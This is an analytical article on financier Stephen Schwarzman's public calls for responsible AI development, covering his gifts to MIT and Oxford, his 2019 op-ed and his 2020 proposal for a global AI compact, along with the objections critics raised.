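# Stephen Schwarzman's public calls for responsible AI development

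## 2015 to 2018: how Schwarzman came to AI, and the MIT gift

Stephen Schwarzman is an American financier, the co-founder and chief executive of Blackstone, an investment firm that manages about $1.3 trillion and is a large owner of data centres. Since 2018 he has argued in public that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring large benefits and serious risks, and that universities, companies and governments should shape it together. In October 2018 he gave $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a new college of computing, and in 2019 he gave £150 million to Oxford for a humanities centre with an institute for AI ethics. He followed these gifts with op-eds, interviews and a 2020 proposal for shared international rules.

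Schwarzman has no technical training. He studied at Yale and Harvard Business School, worked at the bank Lehman Brothers, and left to found Blackstone with Peter Peterson in 1985. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘The Path to a Better Life’* (2019), he did not regularly use a computer when he made the MIT gift. He is a major Republican donor, and from December 2016 he chaired President Trump's Strategic and Policy Forum, a panel of business executives that disbanded in 2017. In 2013 he gave $100 million to start Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing modelled on the Rhodes Scholarship. His interest in AI began in China, where he returned repeatedly to raise money for the programme.

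### From Beijing to MIT

In 2015, on a bus in Beijing, Schwarzman happened to sit next to Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Ma told him that AI would soon change drug development, education and how people work in every industry. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a February 2024 profile that Blackstone reposted on its website. At a conference in Miami that week, Schwarzman said he had never heard the words "artificial intelligence" before Ma used them.

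He then asked other people in the business and got conflicting answers. Beltran (2024) reported from Miami, in *Blackstone CEO Stephen Schwarzman sees peril in “not bright” criminals*, that Elon Musk was very cautious, Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, was very enthusiastic, and Bill Gates was somewhere in the middle. Schwarzman said the disagreement made him study the subject, because he could not see how well-informed people held such different views of one technology. These are his recollections nine years later, but the core of the story predates the ChatGPT boom. In October 2018, Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* mentioned his conversation with Ma.

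About a year after the bus ride, Schwarzman asked L. Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer who was then MIT's president, why AI had not taken off. Reif answered that computers had only just become powerful enough to put the theory into practice, and that use of AI would now grow quickly. Schwarzman saw that growth on his visits to China in 2017 and 2018, where he learned about a used-car company that had AI evaluate its fleet. He told the Journal that he worried the United States was falling behind.

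The idea for the college came mostly from MIT. Susan Silbey, then chair of the MIT faculty, wrote in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2018) that Reif began discussing a possible school of computing with faculty officers in November 2017, and that the proposal came from some of the computer scientists. Reif wanted to double the number of faculty with computing expertise. He also wanted more "bilinguals", people trained both in computing and in another field, such as history or biology. Schwarzman's contribution was to make the plan bigger. Inside Philanthropy, citing the New York Times, reported that he urged Reif to go further, and by the summer of 2018 the plan had a price of about $1 billion. In a letter to the MIT community (MIT, 2018), Reif wrote that the gift "gave us the power to take decisive action".

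### What he said in October 2018

MIT announced the gift on 15 October 2018. The press release, MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* (2018), contains Schwarzman's first detailed public statements on AI. They combine three claims that need different kinds of support.

One, which can be called the competitiveness argument, is that the United States must lead in AI to protect its economy and security. Schwarzman said the country had no more important task than using AI responsibly "so that we remain competitive globally" and make discoveries that benefit all of society. His sentence presents responsibility as a way of staying competitive. The explicit mention of national security in the release is MIT's, not his. He also hoped the gift would serve as a "clarion call" for massive government investment.

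He offered no measure of how far behind the country was, and the example of a used-car dealer is weak evidence of national decline. Reif gave a more qualified picture at the college's launch, saying that China was very strong in certain applied areas while the United States had unrivalled strengths in education and research. Leading in AI may let a country set the standards for everyone else, but fear of coming second also gives it a reason to skip its own safety checks, a problem Schwarzman did not address in the release.

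He also warned that "left unchecked, these technologies could ultimately hurt more people than they help", which is a strong statement from a supporter of AI. He named no law, regulator or test that would serve as a check. He spoke of "a shared understanding of their moral implications", and the only victims he identified were the people most exposed to changes in the workforce. The warning is a good reason to pay for ethics teaching, but it gives much less guidance on what to do about a harmful system that a company has already built.

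Schwarzman also said higher education could be the incubator for solving these problems "in ways the private and public sectors cannot", because it brings together the best minds in AI research, development and ethics. He has a point, since a university can have a philosopher and an engineer teach the same class, and it has no quarterly sales target. But it cannot set rules for companies or outspend them. Bernhardt Trout, an MIT chemical engineer who welcomed the college, pointed out in the MIT Faculty Newsletter that even this investment looked small beside Silicon Valley's.

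MIT also had ties to business. Xconomy's *MIT Raises $650M for New College to Advance A.I* noted that IBM was putting $240 million over ten years into a joint AI laboratory there, and Rometty and Apple's Tim Cook both praised the announcement. Schwarzman was asking the government for money at the same time. His claim holds up better in a more modest form, which is that universities can train people and study questions that companies have little reason to pursue. Even that takes time. In July 2026, Di Mento observed in *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI's Trajectory?* that companies had put AI products in consumers' hands while MIT was getting its programme under way.

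The release makes many ethical promises, nearly all of them MIT's. Trout counted 25 uses of "ethics" and related words in the article and an accompanying question-and-answer page. Schwarzman used the word twice in the article, once to say that the college's attention to ethics "matters enormously to me". MIT undertook to develop new curricula connecting computing with other disciplines and to hold forums on AI policy for leaders from government, business, universities and journalism. It also promised graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, seed grants for faculty, and fellowships for outsiders.

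MIT also promised 50 new faculty posts in computing, half for the college itself and half for joint appointments with other departments. It reserved none of them for ethics, though people sometimes count them among the ethics commitments.

### Ethics or competition?

Four months later Schwarzman was blunter. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he hoped the gift would start an arms race among universities. It might even bring on a "Sputnik moment", with federal money going to AI and quantum computing much as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had shocked Washington into spending heavily on science. The article quotes him directly as saying, "This is something where you do not want to be second," but "arms race" and "Sputnik moment" appear in the reporter's paraphrase and may not be his exact words.

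He repeated the point at the launch on 28 February 2019, saying he had been interested in "taking U.S. competitiveness and really punching it up", according to MIT News' *For founders of new college of computing, the human element is paramount*. Reif told the Chronicle that Schwarzman saw the gift as a way to help the country.

Schwarzman intended to set off an arms race among American universities, reasoning that if MIT brought AI into every department, the others would have to respond. It is hard to say how much the gift added, because rivals were already expanding their AI work. Xconomy listed a new bachelor's degree in AI at Carnegie Mellon and corporate AI partnerships in Toronto and Montreal, all of which predated the announcement. Schwarzman did follow through on federal funding. The Journal profile on Blackstone's site says he worked behind the scenes for the CHIPS and Science Act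 of 2022 and was particularly interested in its funding for AI, quantum computing and the National Science Foundation.

There is also evidence that ethical concerns motivated Schwarzman. Inside Philanthropy's summary of the New York Times interview described him as particularly fascinated by AI's ethical and workplace implications. Weeks before the MIT announcement, he gave Harvard Business School $5 million for case studies on what AI would do to business, and he told the Chronicle that such technologies need study "before the technologies themselves just get introduced to the world". At the MIT launch, he talked about workers who get "dislocated". His next large gift went to Oxford, for a centre that would house work on AI ethics, which is hard to explain as an effort to make America more competitive.

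Schwarzman's main motive for the MIT gift seems to have been competition with China. He gave that reason when speaking off the cuff, it fits the trips that prompted his interest, and MIT understood it that way. Ethics looks more like a condition he cared about and wanted built in. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China but also to stay on good terms with it. He said he started the Beijing scholarships because he feared that American populism would turn against China, and China's sovereign wealth fund invests in Blackstone's funds.

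By 2026 Di Mento was describing the two motives as a single goal, a more ethical generation of AI leaders who would help American companies dominate the field. Schwarzman told her the good parts of AI would probably exceed what people had imagined, "but on the negative side, we can't just let things happen".

### The objections at MIT

The first criticism came from faculty within weeks and concerned the college's design more than the donor. Silbey wrote that MIT had created the college without yet designing it. Some colleagues expected a bigger computer science department, while others wanted an organisation that would make visible the human preferences inside digital technologies.

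Haynes Miller, a mathematician, feared that MIT would become a "Massachusetts Institute of Computing", with computing at the center and the five existing schools at the edge. He worried most that the joint appointments could carry machine-learning techniques to other departments and bring nothing back. This matters to the ethical case for the college, which depends on historians and philosophers having some influence on the engineers.

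Schwarzman's role as donor drew criticism in February 2019, when MIT was preparing a three-day celebration with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, among the speakers. Eighteen students, staff, faculty and alumni signed an op-ed in the student newspaper, The Tech, titled *Celebrating war criminals at MIT’s ‘ethical’ College of Computing* (2019). They objected that Schwarzman had advised Trump, that Blackstone had spent millions opposing an affordable-housing measure in California, and that he had hosted Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, after the Saudi government invested $20 billion with Blackstone. They argued that a college with such a funder and speaker could not credibly claim to lead on ethics, and asked MIT to cancel the celebration and apologise for inviting Kissinger. The Yale Daily News reported that critics at MIT also wanted the university to return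 the money and rename the college, though the op-ed contains neither demand.

MIT went ahead with the College of Computing celebration on 28 February. While Schwarzman and Reif spoke indoors, protesters gathered outside the student center with a one-storey inflatable missile. The Tech's *Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration* (2019) reports an organiser's estimate that the crowd peaked at about 150. A petition with 157 signatures asked MIT to keep defence-industry money out of the college and to withdraw the appointment of its dean, Dan Huttenlocher, who sat on Amazon's board. One organiser, the MIT software engineer Alice Pote, said the push for AI was part of the Defense Department's strategy for competing with rival powers. Her complaint was the closest that month to Schwarzman's own reasoning, because the national competition that made her suspicious was a reason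 he had given for the college.

Late that year, Miller returned to the subject in *The SCoC, Giving Back*, objecting to the source of the money. He wrote that by early 2015 Blackstone had spent about $10 billion on 48,000 private homes, usually bought at auction or through foreclosure. He called the gift a transfer of wealth to MIT from homeowners, disproportionately Black and Hispanic, who had lost their houses. The purchases are fair to raise, but "transfer" is too strong a word for them, since Miller does not say that Blackstone caused the foreclosures. He also predicted that MIT would struggle to find other donors once it had sold the naming rights, and would have to divert general funds. According to Di Mento, MIT has since reached its $1 billion target, which resolves the concern about donors but does not show whether MIT diverted general funds.

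Blackstone said that advancing AI responsibly "should transcend politics" and that Schwarzman was proud to support free and open discussion of the technology (Kary, 2019, *Schwarzman College at MIT Spurs Outcry by Students, Faculty*). MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, defended the invitation to Kissinger by pointing to Kissinger's essay in The Atlantic on the dangers of AI. He hoped the event would "allow for many voices" (Lantow, *Met by protesters, Kissinger speaks at MIT on AI*). These statements were brief, and neither Blackstone nor MIT answered the charges about housing or Saudi Arabia in them. Reasonable people differ on whether a donor's business record should disqualify him from funding work on ethics, but Blackstone's reply did not address that question.

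### What the college has taught since

By 2018, more than 1,000 students had already taken Trout's voluntary ethics course for engineers, including over a tenth of each MIT class in the years just before. In 2020, the college added a programme called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC). It mainly adds ethics material to existing technical courses, so that a student taking machine learning encounters the ethical questions there without having to choose an ethics class.

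In April 2022 MIT News reported that the programme had worked with about 80 faculty members and that more than 2,100 students had taken courses with its material in the previous year, about 500 of them in the humanities, management and architecture schools. A 2026 list from the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing has 16 subjects with SERC content. Half are computer science courses, including Introduction to Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, and the rest range from national security policy to the history of social science. The list does not give enrolments, and the 2022 figure counts anyone whose course included any of the material, whether one homework problem or several weeks.

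Other parts of MIT's 2018 promise arrived more slowly. The seed grants for faculty began only in 2024 and had gone to 24 projects by February 2026, according to MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*. SERC also publishes case studies twice a year and pairs students with postdoctoral mentors to work on ethical problems. The college ran an AI Policy Forum in 2021 and 2022. In spring 2024, MIT Better World described the college as still working toward the 50 posts. By then some 360 undergraduates, about 8 per cent of the total, were putting the "bilingual" idea into practice by taking majors that combine computer science with another field.

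A full course called Ethics of Computing followed in autumn 2024, with the philosopher Brad Skow and the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama lecturing on alternate days. MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* (2025) describes a class on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants at twice the rate of white ones. Skow gave the students several conflicting definitions of fairness and asked whether the finding proved the software biased under each one. The course now also covers AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave.

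Schwarzman wanted the college to produce more ethical leaders. Skow avoids promising that the class will do this. He and Solar-Lezama designed it to teach students how to reason about questions that need both technical and philosophical knowledge, rather than to make sure that MIT's programmers "always do the right thing", as he said an outsider might expect.

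## 2019: the Washington Post op-ed and the Oxford gift

Three months after MIT announced his gift, Schwarzman (2019) argued more fully for responsible AI in a Washington Post op-ed, *Can we make artificial intelligence ethical?* He opened by saying that he was not an engineer, coder or scientist but had spent years working out which industries would grow and which would decline. His gift to Oxford followed that June, and in interviews about it he cited the internet as a warning.

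### The argument of the op-ed

Schwarzman began with competitiveness, arguing that AI would reshape the world as the printing press and the internet had, so the United States had to remain "the lead player". But he complained that people too often thought of competitiveness only as making AI more powerful, when the country also had to make sure that AI "has the right impact". He argued that the two were connected because AI would reach its potential only if the public came to believe that it benefits society.

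He then said that an ethical approach begins with asking whether one should use AI in a given situation, as well as whether one can. He wanted companies to take the lead on the practical problems: finding ways to keep bias out of algorithms, deciding when to tell consumers about the use of AI, addressing privacy concerns, and responding to employees who fear for their jobs. He also cited an article by Thomas Davenport and Vivek Katyal in the MIT Sloan Management Review to support the point that AI often works best alongside people. Someone has to judge whether content is "inappropriate", for example, and he thought such work would benefit from people who know both AI and another field, such as history.

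Schwarzman wanted a long-term understanding of the values AI should reflect, and rules that would give people confidence that it did. He wrote that these "won't come from Silicon Valley alone". He considered universities the right place to work on both the technology and its implications, because they are full of critical thinkers and "insulated from short-term market pressures". He also wanted the federal government to spend much more on AI and coordinate more on ethics and the workplace.

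He divided the work in much the same way in an undated interview with the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, saying that the ethics of AI "must be developed hand in hand with the science". When the interviewer asked how AI would affect Blackstone, he answered in terms of returns, saying that each of its businesses had to consider the potential for disruption when making investments. Blackstone buys whole companies, so it could also ask how they use AI and whether they should. He puts that question to everyone in the op-ed but did not raise it in the interview.

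### Rules with no enforcer

Schwarzman called for rules but proposed none. He named no agency to write them and no penalty for companies that broke them. The op-ed treats disclosure, for example, as something for companies to explore. A rule might instead require banks to tell applicants when software has turned them down for a loan, and let a regulator fine banks that don't. Without such a rule, a company that takes disclosure seriously may lose business to one that doesn't, and companies can't easily solve this problem on their own.

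His description of universities has a weakness too. He called them insulated from the market in an article defending a college that an investor had paid to found, at a university where IBM was funding an AI laboratory. His qualifier "short-term" matters, because a professor with tenure can spend ten years on a question that no company would pay for. But a university that hopes for another large gift has a reason to be cautious about the donor's business, even if the donor never interferes, and Blackstone's business includes companies whose workers AI may replace.

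In Schwarzman's defence, he was writing a newspaper column, and a detailed rule from early 2019 would probably have missed chatbots. He also offered two precedents for this kind of collaboration, the Human Genome Project and the early internet. The genome project is a fairly good precedent. The federal agencies that ran it set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their genome project budgets to study its ethical, legal and social implications, and in 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. So a country can pay for the research first and write the law once it understands the problem. But Schwarzman didn't ask for a fixed share of funding for ethics or for an eventual law.

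The early internet is a worse example. Federal money and university researchers built it, which supports Schwarzman's case for funding. But he also used it to argue for a bigger government role in ethics and the workplace, and five months later he told interviewers that the people who built the internet had ignored its harms.

### The truck drivers

In the op-ed's one worked example, Schwarzman expected trucking and ride-sharing companies to be among the first to use self-driving vehicles. He asked what would then happen to the drivers, owners and operators, who numbered "at least 3.5 million in trucking alone". He answered that an ethical approach would try to understand and develop new opportunities for them as demand for drivers fell, but he did not say what those opportunities were or who would pay for them.

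Nearly eight years later, people still drive almost all of America's trucks. Heavy-truck drivers held about 2.2 million jobs in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, and the agency projects growth of 4 per cent by 2034. But payrolls at trucking companies, which exclude self-employed drivers, fell by about 26,000 during 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted*. They had barely recovered by October 2026, when the bureau put them at about 1.47 million.

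Driverless trucks can't explain that drop, because there are so few of them. Aurora, one of the main developers, had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Four or five long-haul drivers cover about that distance in a year. The manufacturer of Aurora's new trucks aims to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Even if each truck did the work of two drivers, a year's production at that rate would replace about one heavy-truck driver in a thousand.

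The stronger evidence of an effect on jobs so far concerns office workers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that companies had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

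They also cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might account for part of the gap. Another of their findings points more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings ran 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly moved. Even this isn't conclusive, since industries that use a lot of AI may also have overhired the most in 2021.

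If the researchers are right, Schwarzman's remedy doesn't reach the people most affected. A haulage company that replaces its drivers knows who they are and can offer to retrain them. Nobody is responsible for retraining a graduate no firm hired, and the op-ed asks companies to respond only to their employees' fears.

He may yet prove right about truckers. In September 2026, *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimated that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations might have to change jobs over the next decade. It listed transportation and logistics, office support, and retail among the fields with the most jobs to lose. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), however, forecasts that jobs in transportation and material moving will grow by 4.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative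 jobs shrink by 4 per cent. Schwarzman did not mention office support, where both sources forecast a decline.

A California court case gives some idea of the kind of rule he left out. The state lifted its ban on testing heavy self-driving trucks in April 2026 and issued the first permits that August, still requiring a safety driver behind the wheel. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued days before the first permits to have the new regulations repealed. The union argues that the Department of Motor Vehicles sidestepped its duty to study the economic impact of driverless trucks and publish the results. Schwarzman also wanted people to understand the impact on drivers, but drivers can go to court to enforce a legal duty to publish a study.

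### The gift to Oxford

Oxford announced the gift on 19 June 2019. In *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, the university described the gift as its largest single donation since the Renaissance. As at MIT, the idea came from the university. Oxford had discussed a humanities building for more than a decade, and the Yale Daily News, citing the Guardian, reported that Oxford's vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, took a proposal to Schwarzman in 2017.

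Oxford's plan for the £150 million gift, as announced, was mostly for a building that would bring together seven subject areas, from music to theology, with a new library and a 500-seat concert hall. The Oxford institute was one part of the plan, within the Faculty of Philosophy, and Oxford did not say in the announcement how much of the money it would receive. Some headlines, including Hellard's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, made it sound as though the full amount was for AI research.

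The university argued that the humanities had helped guide the debate on medical ethics 30 years earlier and could now do the same for AI. In a more general statement, Schwarzman said he hoped the institute would explore "crucial questions affecting the workplace and society".

He was more forthcoming in interviews. He told the BBC that AI was "really unstoppable", but also that technology "can't be allowed to just do whatever it wants because it can". These statements are consistent if he meant that AI will arrive regardless, but people can still choose how to introduce it. He seems to have been worried partly about speed. Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, reported that he told the Associated Press AI could cause high unemployment and "could destabilize society if it happens too fast". He did not suggest a way to slow it down in that article or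 in his published BBC remarks.

Schwarzman told the BBC that most governments were "utterly unprepared" and would have to rely on universities like Oxford to help them think the problem through. Advising governments is a sensible job for a university, and his comment clarifies the division of roles, which the op-ed left vague. Academics would advise and governments would act, so the plan depends on governments he had just described as unprepared.

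### The comparison with the internet

That week, Schwarzman told the BBC's Today programme that computer scientists had invented the internet and "threw it out there because they thought it was cool", the Express & Star reported in *American billionaire gives Oxford University £150m for AI ethics centre*. He said they had been right about the benefits of connecting people, but "what they forgot were all the negatives". He mentioned cyberbullying and a lack of freedom of speech. To the Associated Press, he also mentioned fake news and its effects on democracy.

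The comparison supports teaching ethics to technologists. The internet's inventors did unintended harm through inattention. People who build AI are in a similar position, because they too work on what interests them and may not think about misuse. If they learned to look for harms while designing a system, they could prevent some of them while changes are still easy to make. Once billions of people depend on a technology, governments have to fix it from outside, and Schwarzman thought they had struggled to do that with the internet.

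But the researchers who built the early internet in the 1970s, as a network for a small number of institutions, could hardly have foreseen social media. Decades later, companies created much of the harm Schwarzman described when they designed services to hold people's attention and sell advertising, and many of their engineers knew about the problems. A course in ethics helps people notice harms they would have missed, but does much less to stop profitable ones. Schwarzman's examples also conflict, since controlling cyberbullying usually means restricting what people can say. That conflict is a fair argument for involving philosophers, but it also suggests that the inventors' forgetfulness was only part of the problem.

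Schwarzman did not explicitly call for ethical training, though the case for it follows from what he said and from what he paid for at MIT. In these interviews, he came closest when he said that scientists "want AI introduced in an ethical way" so that they can avoid the downsides, a remark quoted in The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity*. He was more explicit in the op-ed, where he wrote of young people from all disciplines whom "we train to think critically about AI", but he gave American leadership as the reason for training them and did not say that engineers should have to study ethics.

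### How he framed the two gifts

At MIT, Schwarzman had talked mainly about keeping the United States competitive. When he gave to Oxford, he praised the humanities as "core to western civilisation" and told the Associated Press that the purpose was "to protect society". Some of this difference reflects the audience, since a donor to a British university would be unlikely to dwell on American leadership. In another version of the University of Oxford's announcement, he called the gift evidence of his confidence in Britain's future at a time of "unprecedented political uncertainty", three years after the Brexit vote. The op-ed, which he wrote between the two gifts, covers both national leadership and the protection of workers and the public, and he raised the subject of jobs on all three occasions.

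The gifts also differ in that MIT adds ethics to the courses future engineers take, while Oxford set up a separate institute among philosophers. Those philosophers can study AI at length and advise governments, but they don't train many of the people who build it. The internet comparison Schwarzman used to explain the Oxford gift is therefore a better argument for the MIT gift.

### The objections at Oxford

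When the BBC asked Richardson about people who might be uncomfortable with money from an adviser to President Trump, she said she imagined there would be very few. In September a group of academics, students, councillors and local organisations published an open letter against the gift. The student newspaper Cherwell first counted 42 signatories. The Yale Daily News later counted 94, including 23 faculty members, and the total passed 100 by November.

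The signatories wrote that Oxford would build the centre with the proceeds of "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people across the world". They noted that Leilani Farha, the United Nations special rapporteur on housing, had criticised Blackstone as a landlord, and that Blackstone had a stake in Hidrovias, a Brazilian shipping company they linked to deforestation in the Amazon. They wanted Oxford to publish how it had vetted Schwarzman. Common Ground, one of the groups that signed, wanted the university to reject the money. Danny Dorling, an Oxford geography professor, told the Yale Daily News that accepting it taught students that the "greedy and nasty" could be rewarded too.

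Blackstone called the charges false. Its spokesman told Cherwell that the firm had created more than 64,000 rental homes since 2012, and that Hidrovias had no interest in the Amazon road at the centre of the story (the full reply is in Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action*, 2019). The point about the road is relevant but incomplete. Jacob (2019) reported in *Too Close for Comfort* that, according to an evaluation by the World Bank's investment arm, the company's nearby port was likely to speed up the conversion of natural habitat into farmland. Jacob belonged to Common Ground, so he was not a neutral reporter, though he printed Blackstone's side at some length.

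He also gave the most detailed account of the secrecy. The negotiations took place under a non-disclosure agreement, faculty members had no say until after the announcement, and Oxford refused to release the findings of its donations committee. The lecturers' union, UCU, made the same complaint. Cherwell reported that the union also wanted Oxford to clarify how it would govern the new AI ethics institute. This was useful to ask because the institute's independence depends on who appoints its staff and chooses what it studies, whatever one thinks of the donor.

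Oxford answered that its committee, which included academics from across the university, had considered "ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues", and that no gift could influence academic freedom or content. Richardson replied more bluntly, "Do you really think we should turn down the biggest gift in modern times?" The university said that publishing the documents could harm its relationship with donors and deter new ones. In a letter that Jacob quotes, Oxford official Max Todd explained that the university "competes for funds with comparable institutions".

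This is a believable reason for confidentiality, but it is hard to reconcile with the op-ed's picture of universities insulated from the market. Oxford was competing in a market for donors, and it kept its ethical review of one of them private partly for that reason. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the university's assurances about the safeguards, though it doesn't follow that the institute's research would be biased.

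Another criticism concerned Oxford's wealth rather than Schwarzman's record. The Zawya commentary *Schwarzman's Oxford gift widens UK university gulf* pointed out that the money was going to one of the country's richest universities while others relied on emergency loans. If governments everywhere need academic advice on AI, it isn't obvious that Oxford was the university that most needed money to provide it.

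Schwarzman had already commented on such protests that February, when the Yale Daily News asked him about MIT. He said that gifts to universities regularly draw "small groups of naysayers", whose views people should still hear, and that administrators and trustees had the long-term perspective and the responsibility. His answer explained who gets to decide but did not address what the critics said about his firm.

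### From the announcement to the opening

The institute began work long before it had a building. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, guided it at the start, and the legal philosopher John Tasioulas became its first director in 2020. Its researchers have since written on subjects such as privacy and democracy, and have worked with care providers on how to use generative AI responsibly in adult social care.

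The centre opened to academics on 13 October 2025, with a public arts programme to follow in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford*. It also houses the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of the internet, the technology Schwarzman had cited as a warning. He said at the opening that the pace of change since 2019 had made the questions about AI "more urgent". He also continued to give to the project, and Oxford puts his total support at £185 million.

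## 2020: the call for a global compact on AI

Schwarzman (2020) gave the same explanation for both of his AI gifts in his January 2020 letter for the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. He had learned what AI would mean for "human development, the workforce and global competitiveness", and he saw an urgent need to prepare society for the changes. The Oxford institute would look at the issues through "a humanities, not technical, lens". The MIT college would make MIT "the first AI-enabled university in the world", a phrase he did not explain.

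On 20 July 2020, Schwarzman argued in China Daily, the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, that countries had to act together on AI. *Amid tech change, world must maximize AI's benefits, minimize its risks* (2020) proposed a "global compact" under which countries would agree on shared rules for researching, introducing and deploying AI.

### Why he wanted a compact

Schwarzman wrote that the experts he had consulted disagreed widely about whether AI would be a force for good. He thought this debate missed the point because people needed to take practical steps now instead of dwelling on "what if?" scenarios. He was partly right, since people who disagree about AI's overall effect can still agree that a hospital should test a diagnostic system before using it. But the right steps depend on which harms one expects. Someone who worries about lost jobs will want retraining, while someone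 who fears losing control of very capable systems may want limits on building them. Schwarzman mentioned retraining but proposed no such limits.

Schwarzman was more troubled that countries treated AI as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. He thought this attitude discouraged cooperation and could slow the most beneficial advances. He wanted countries to share what they learned in healthcare, education and manufacturing, where one country can succeed without harming another.

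The argument is weaker for armed forces, since a military advantage is always an advantage over somebody. Schwarzman seems to have recognised this, as he asked for "mutual regulation" as well as collaboration on national security and autonomous weapons.

Companies, universities and technologists would work with their own government, and "ultimately other governments", to develop standards and regulations. In 2019 Schwarzman had wanted companies to take the lead on the practical problems, so this proposal gave governments a larger role. It also let companies help write the rules they would have to follow. Companies know the technology well, and governments that he had called unprepared would need their help. But a company has reason to prefer rules it already meets or smaller rivals can't afford, and he did not mention unions or consumer groups, which might have objected to such rules.

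### The five principles

Schwarzman thought the foundation for a compact already existed, because organisations around the world had converged on five principles. These principles overlap heavily with the AI Principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019.

| Schwarzman's principle | What he asked for | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Decisions that people can interpret, explain, audit and oversee | Transparency and explainability |
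| Fairness | Technology that promotes inclusivity and does not worsen inequality, bias or discrimination | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Safety | Reliable systems that resist compromise and never cause "foreseeable or unintentional harm" | Robustness, security and safety |
| Responsibility | Clear accountability when an AI decision goes wrong and, where applicable, a compulsory remedy | Accountability |
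| Privacy | Protection of personal information, disclosure of how systems use it, and an easy way to withdraw permission | No separate principle |

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists privacy and responsibility as missing from the OECD's five principles. The difference over responsibility is mostly in wording, since the OECD's accountability principle means much the same thing. The OECD mentions privacy under human-centred values, along with human rights and democracy. Schwarzman made privacy a separate principle and did not mention democracy. He had no equivalent of the OECD's remaining principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, though he touched on inclusivity under fairness.

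His list probably came from a review of published AI ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*, though he did not name it. They found a global convergence on the same five principles, with "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, in place of safety. They also found that organisations differed over how to interpret and implement the principles, a caveat that Schwarzman repeated.

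The convergence was loose. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), the review covered 84 documents, of which 87 per cent mentioned transparency but only 56 per cent mentioned privacy. The reviewers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so a Chinese text could count only if it had been published in one of those languages.

In June 2019 China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee published eight principles of its own. DigiChina (2019), a Stanford translation project, translates their title as *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. The eight headings include fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility, but not transparency. That month the G20, which includes China and the United States, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The two countries had therefore agreed on most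 of Schwarzman's list a year before he proposed it.

That agreement committed them to very little. Both governments had endorsed fairness but disagreed completely about what it required. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, set up an AI governance committee in July 2019, which its chief executive said was the first at any Chinese AI company. Three months later the United States restricted exports to Megvii, accusing it of taking part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

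Some of the principles are also hard to meet as Schwarzman worded them. Any system that makes medical or driving decisions for millions of people will cause some foreseeable harm, so a usable safety rule needs a limit on acceptable harm and a baseline for comparison. A company can delete someone's records when that person withdraws permission, but it can't easily remove what a trained model has already learned from them. Transparency is also difficult. Chen (2020), a journalist covering an AI conference in Shanghai that July, noted that people still did not understand how AI reached its decisions. Auditing is more realistic, because an auditor can compare a system's results for different groups without knowing how it works, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

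### Did the text begin as a speech?

That conference was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which ran from 9 to 11 July 2020. Its speakers also included Jack Ma, who had first told Schwarzman about AI. China Daily's report on the event, *AI to unleash growth, experts say* (He, 2020), quotes Ma and Elon Musk but does not mention Schwarzman. The op-ed has no note about a speech.

Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, does include Schwarzman in its coverage of the conference, and attributes the same five principles to him in the same order and nearly the same words. The Chinese version seems to have come from an English text much like the op-ed, because where Schwarzman asked for "clear accountability", the magazine has a phrase meaning the ability to clear something away, which looks like a mistranslation of "clear".

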